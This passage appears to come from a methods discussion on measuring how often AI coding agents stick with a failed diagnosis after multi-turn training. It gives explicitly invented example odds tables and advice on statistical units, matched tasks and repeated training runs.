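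The main result would be the change in the odds of using the failed diagnosis, comparing the context that includes the failure with the one that does not. Some invented figures show how to read it:

| Version | Uses the failed diagnosis without the failure in context | With the failure in context | Odds multiplied by | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 0.38 | Feedback helps |
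| After training, outcome 1 | 70% | 47% | 0.38 | Stronger preference, same response to feedback |
| After training, outcome 2 | 40% | 35% | 0.81 | Weaker response to feedback |
| After training, outcome 3 | 40% | 10% | 0.17 | Stronger response to feedback |

In outcome 1, the agent perseverates more than twice as often as before, although it responds to feedback just as strongly. The researchers should therefore report the raw perseveration rate, the odds, and the rate of needless switches. If multi-turn training lowers perseveration but raises needless switches by as much, the model may simply have learned to switch strategies more often.

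The analysis should treat each task, not each attempt, as one independent observation. In the frozen-program experiment, all of the 7B model's broken programs came from four of the 27 problems. Gao and colleagues illustrate the danger of counting attempts with a check that accepted 1,877 programs, none of them wrong. If the acceptances were independent, the upper 95% limit on the check's error rate would be 0.16%. Counting the 30 problems instead gives a limit of 9.5%.

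All versions must also attempt the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty can reverse a comparison, as *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found for the length of runs.

If the change in perseveration has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across tasks, 200 tasks would give a 95% interval of about ±5 points. This interval accounts only for variation from the choice of tasks. Training the same model twice can also produce different results, so the researchers should repeat each kind of training at least three times.
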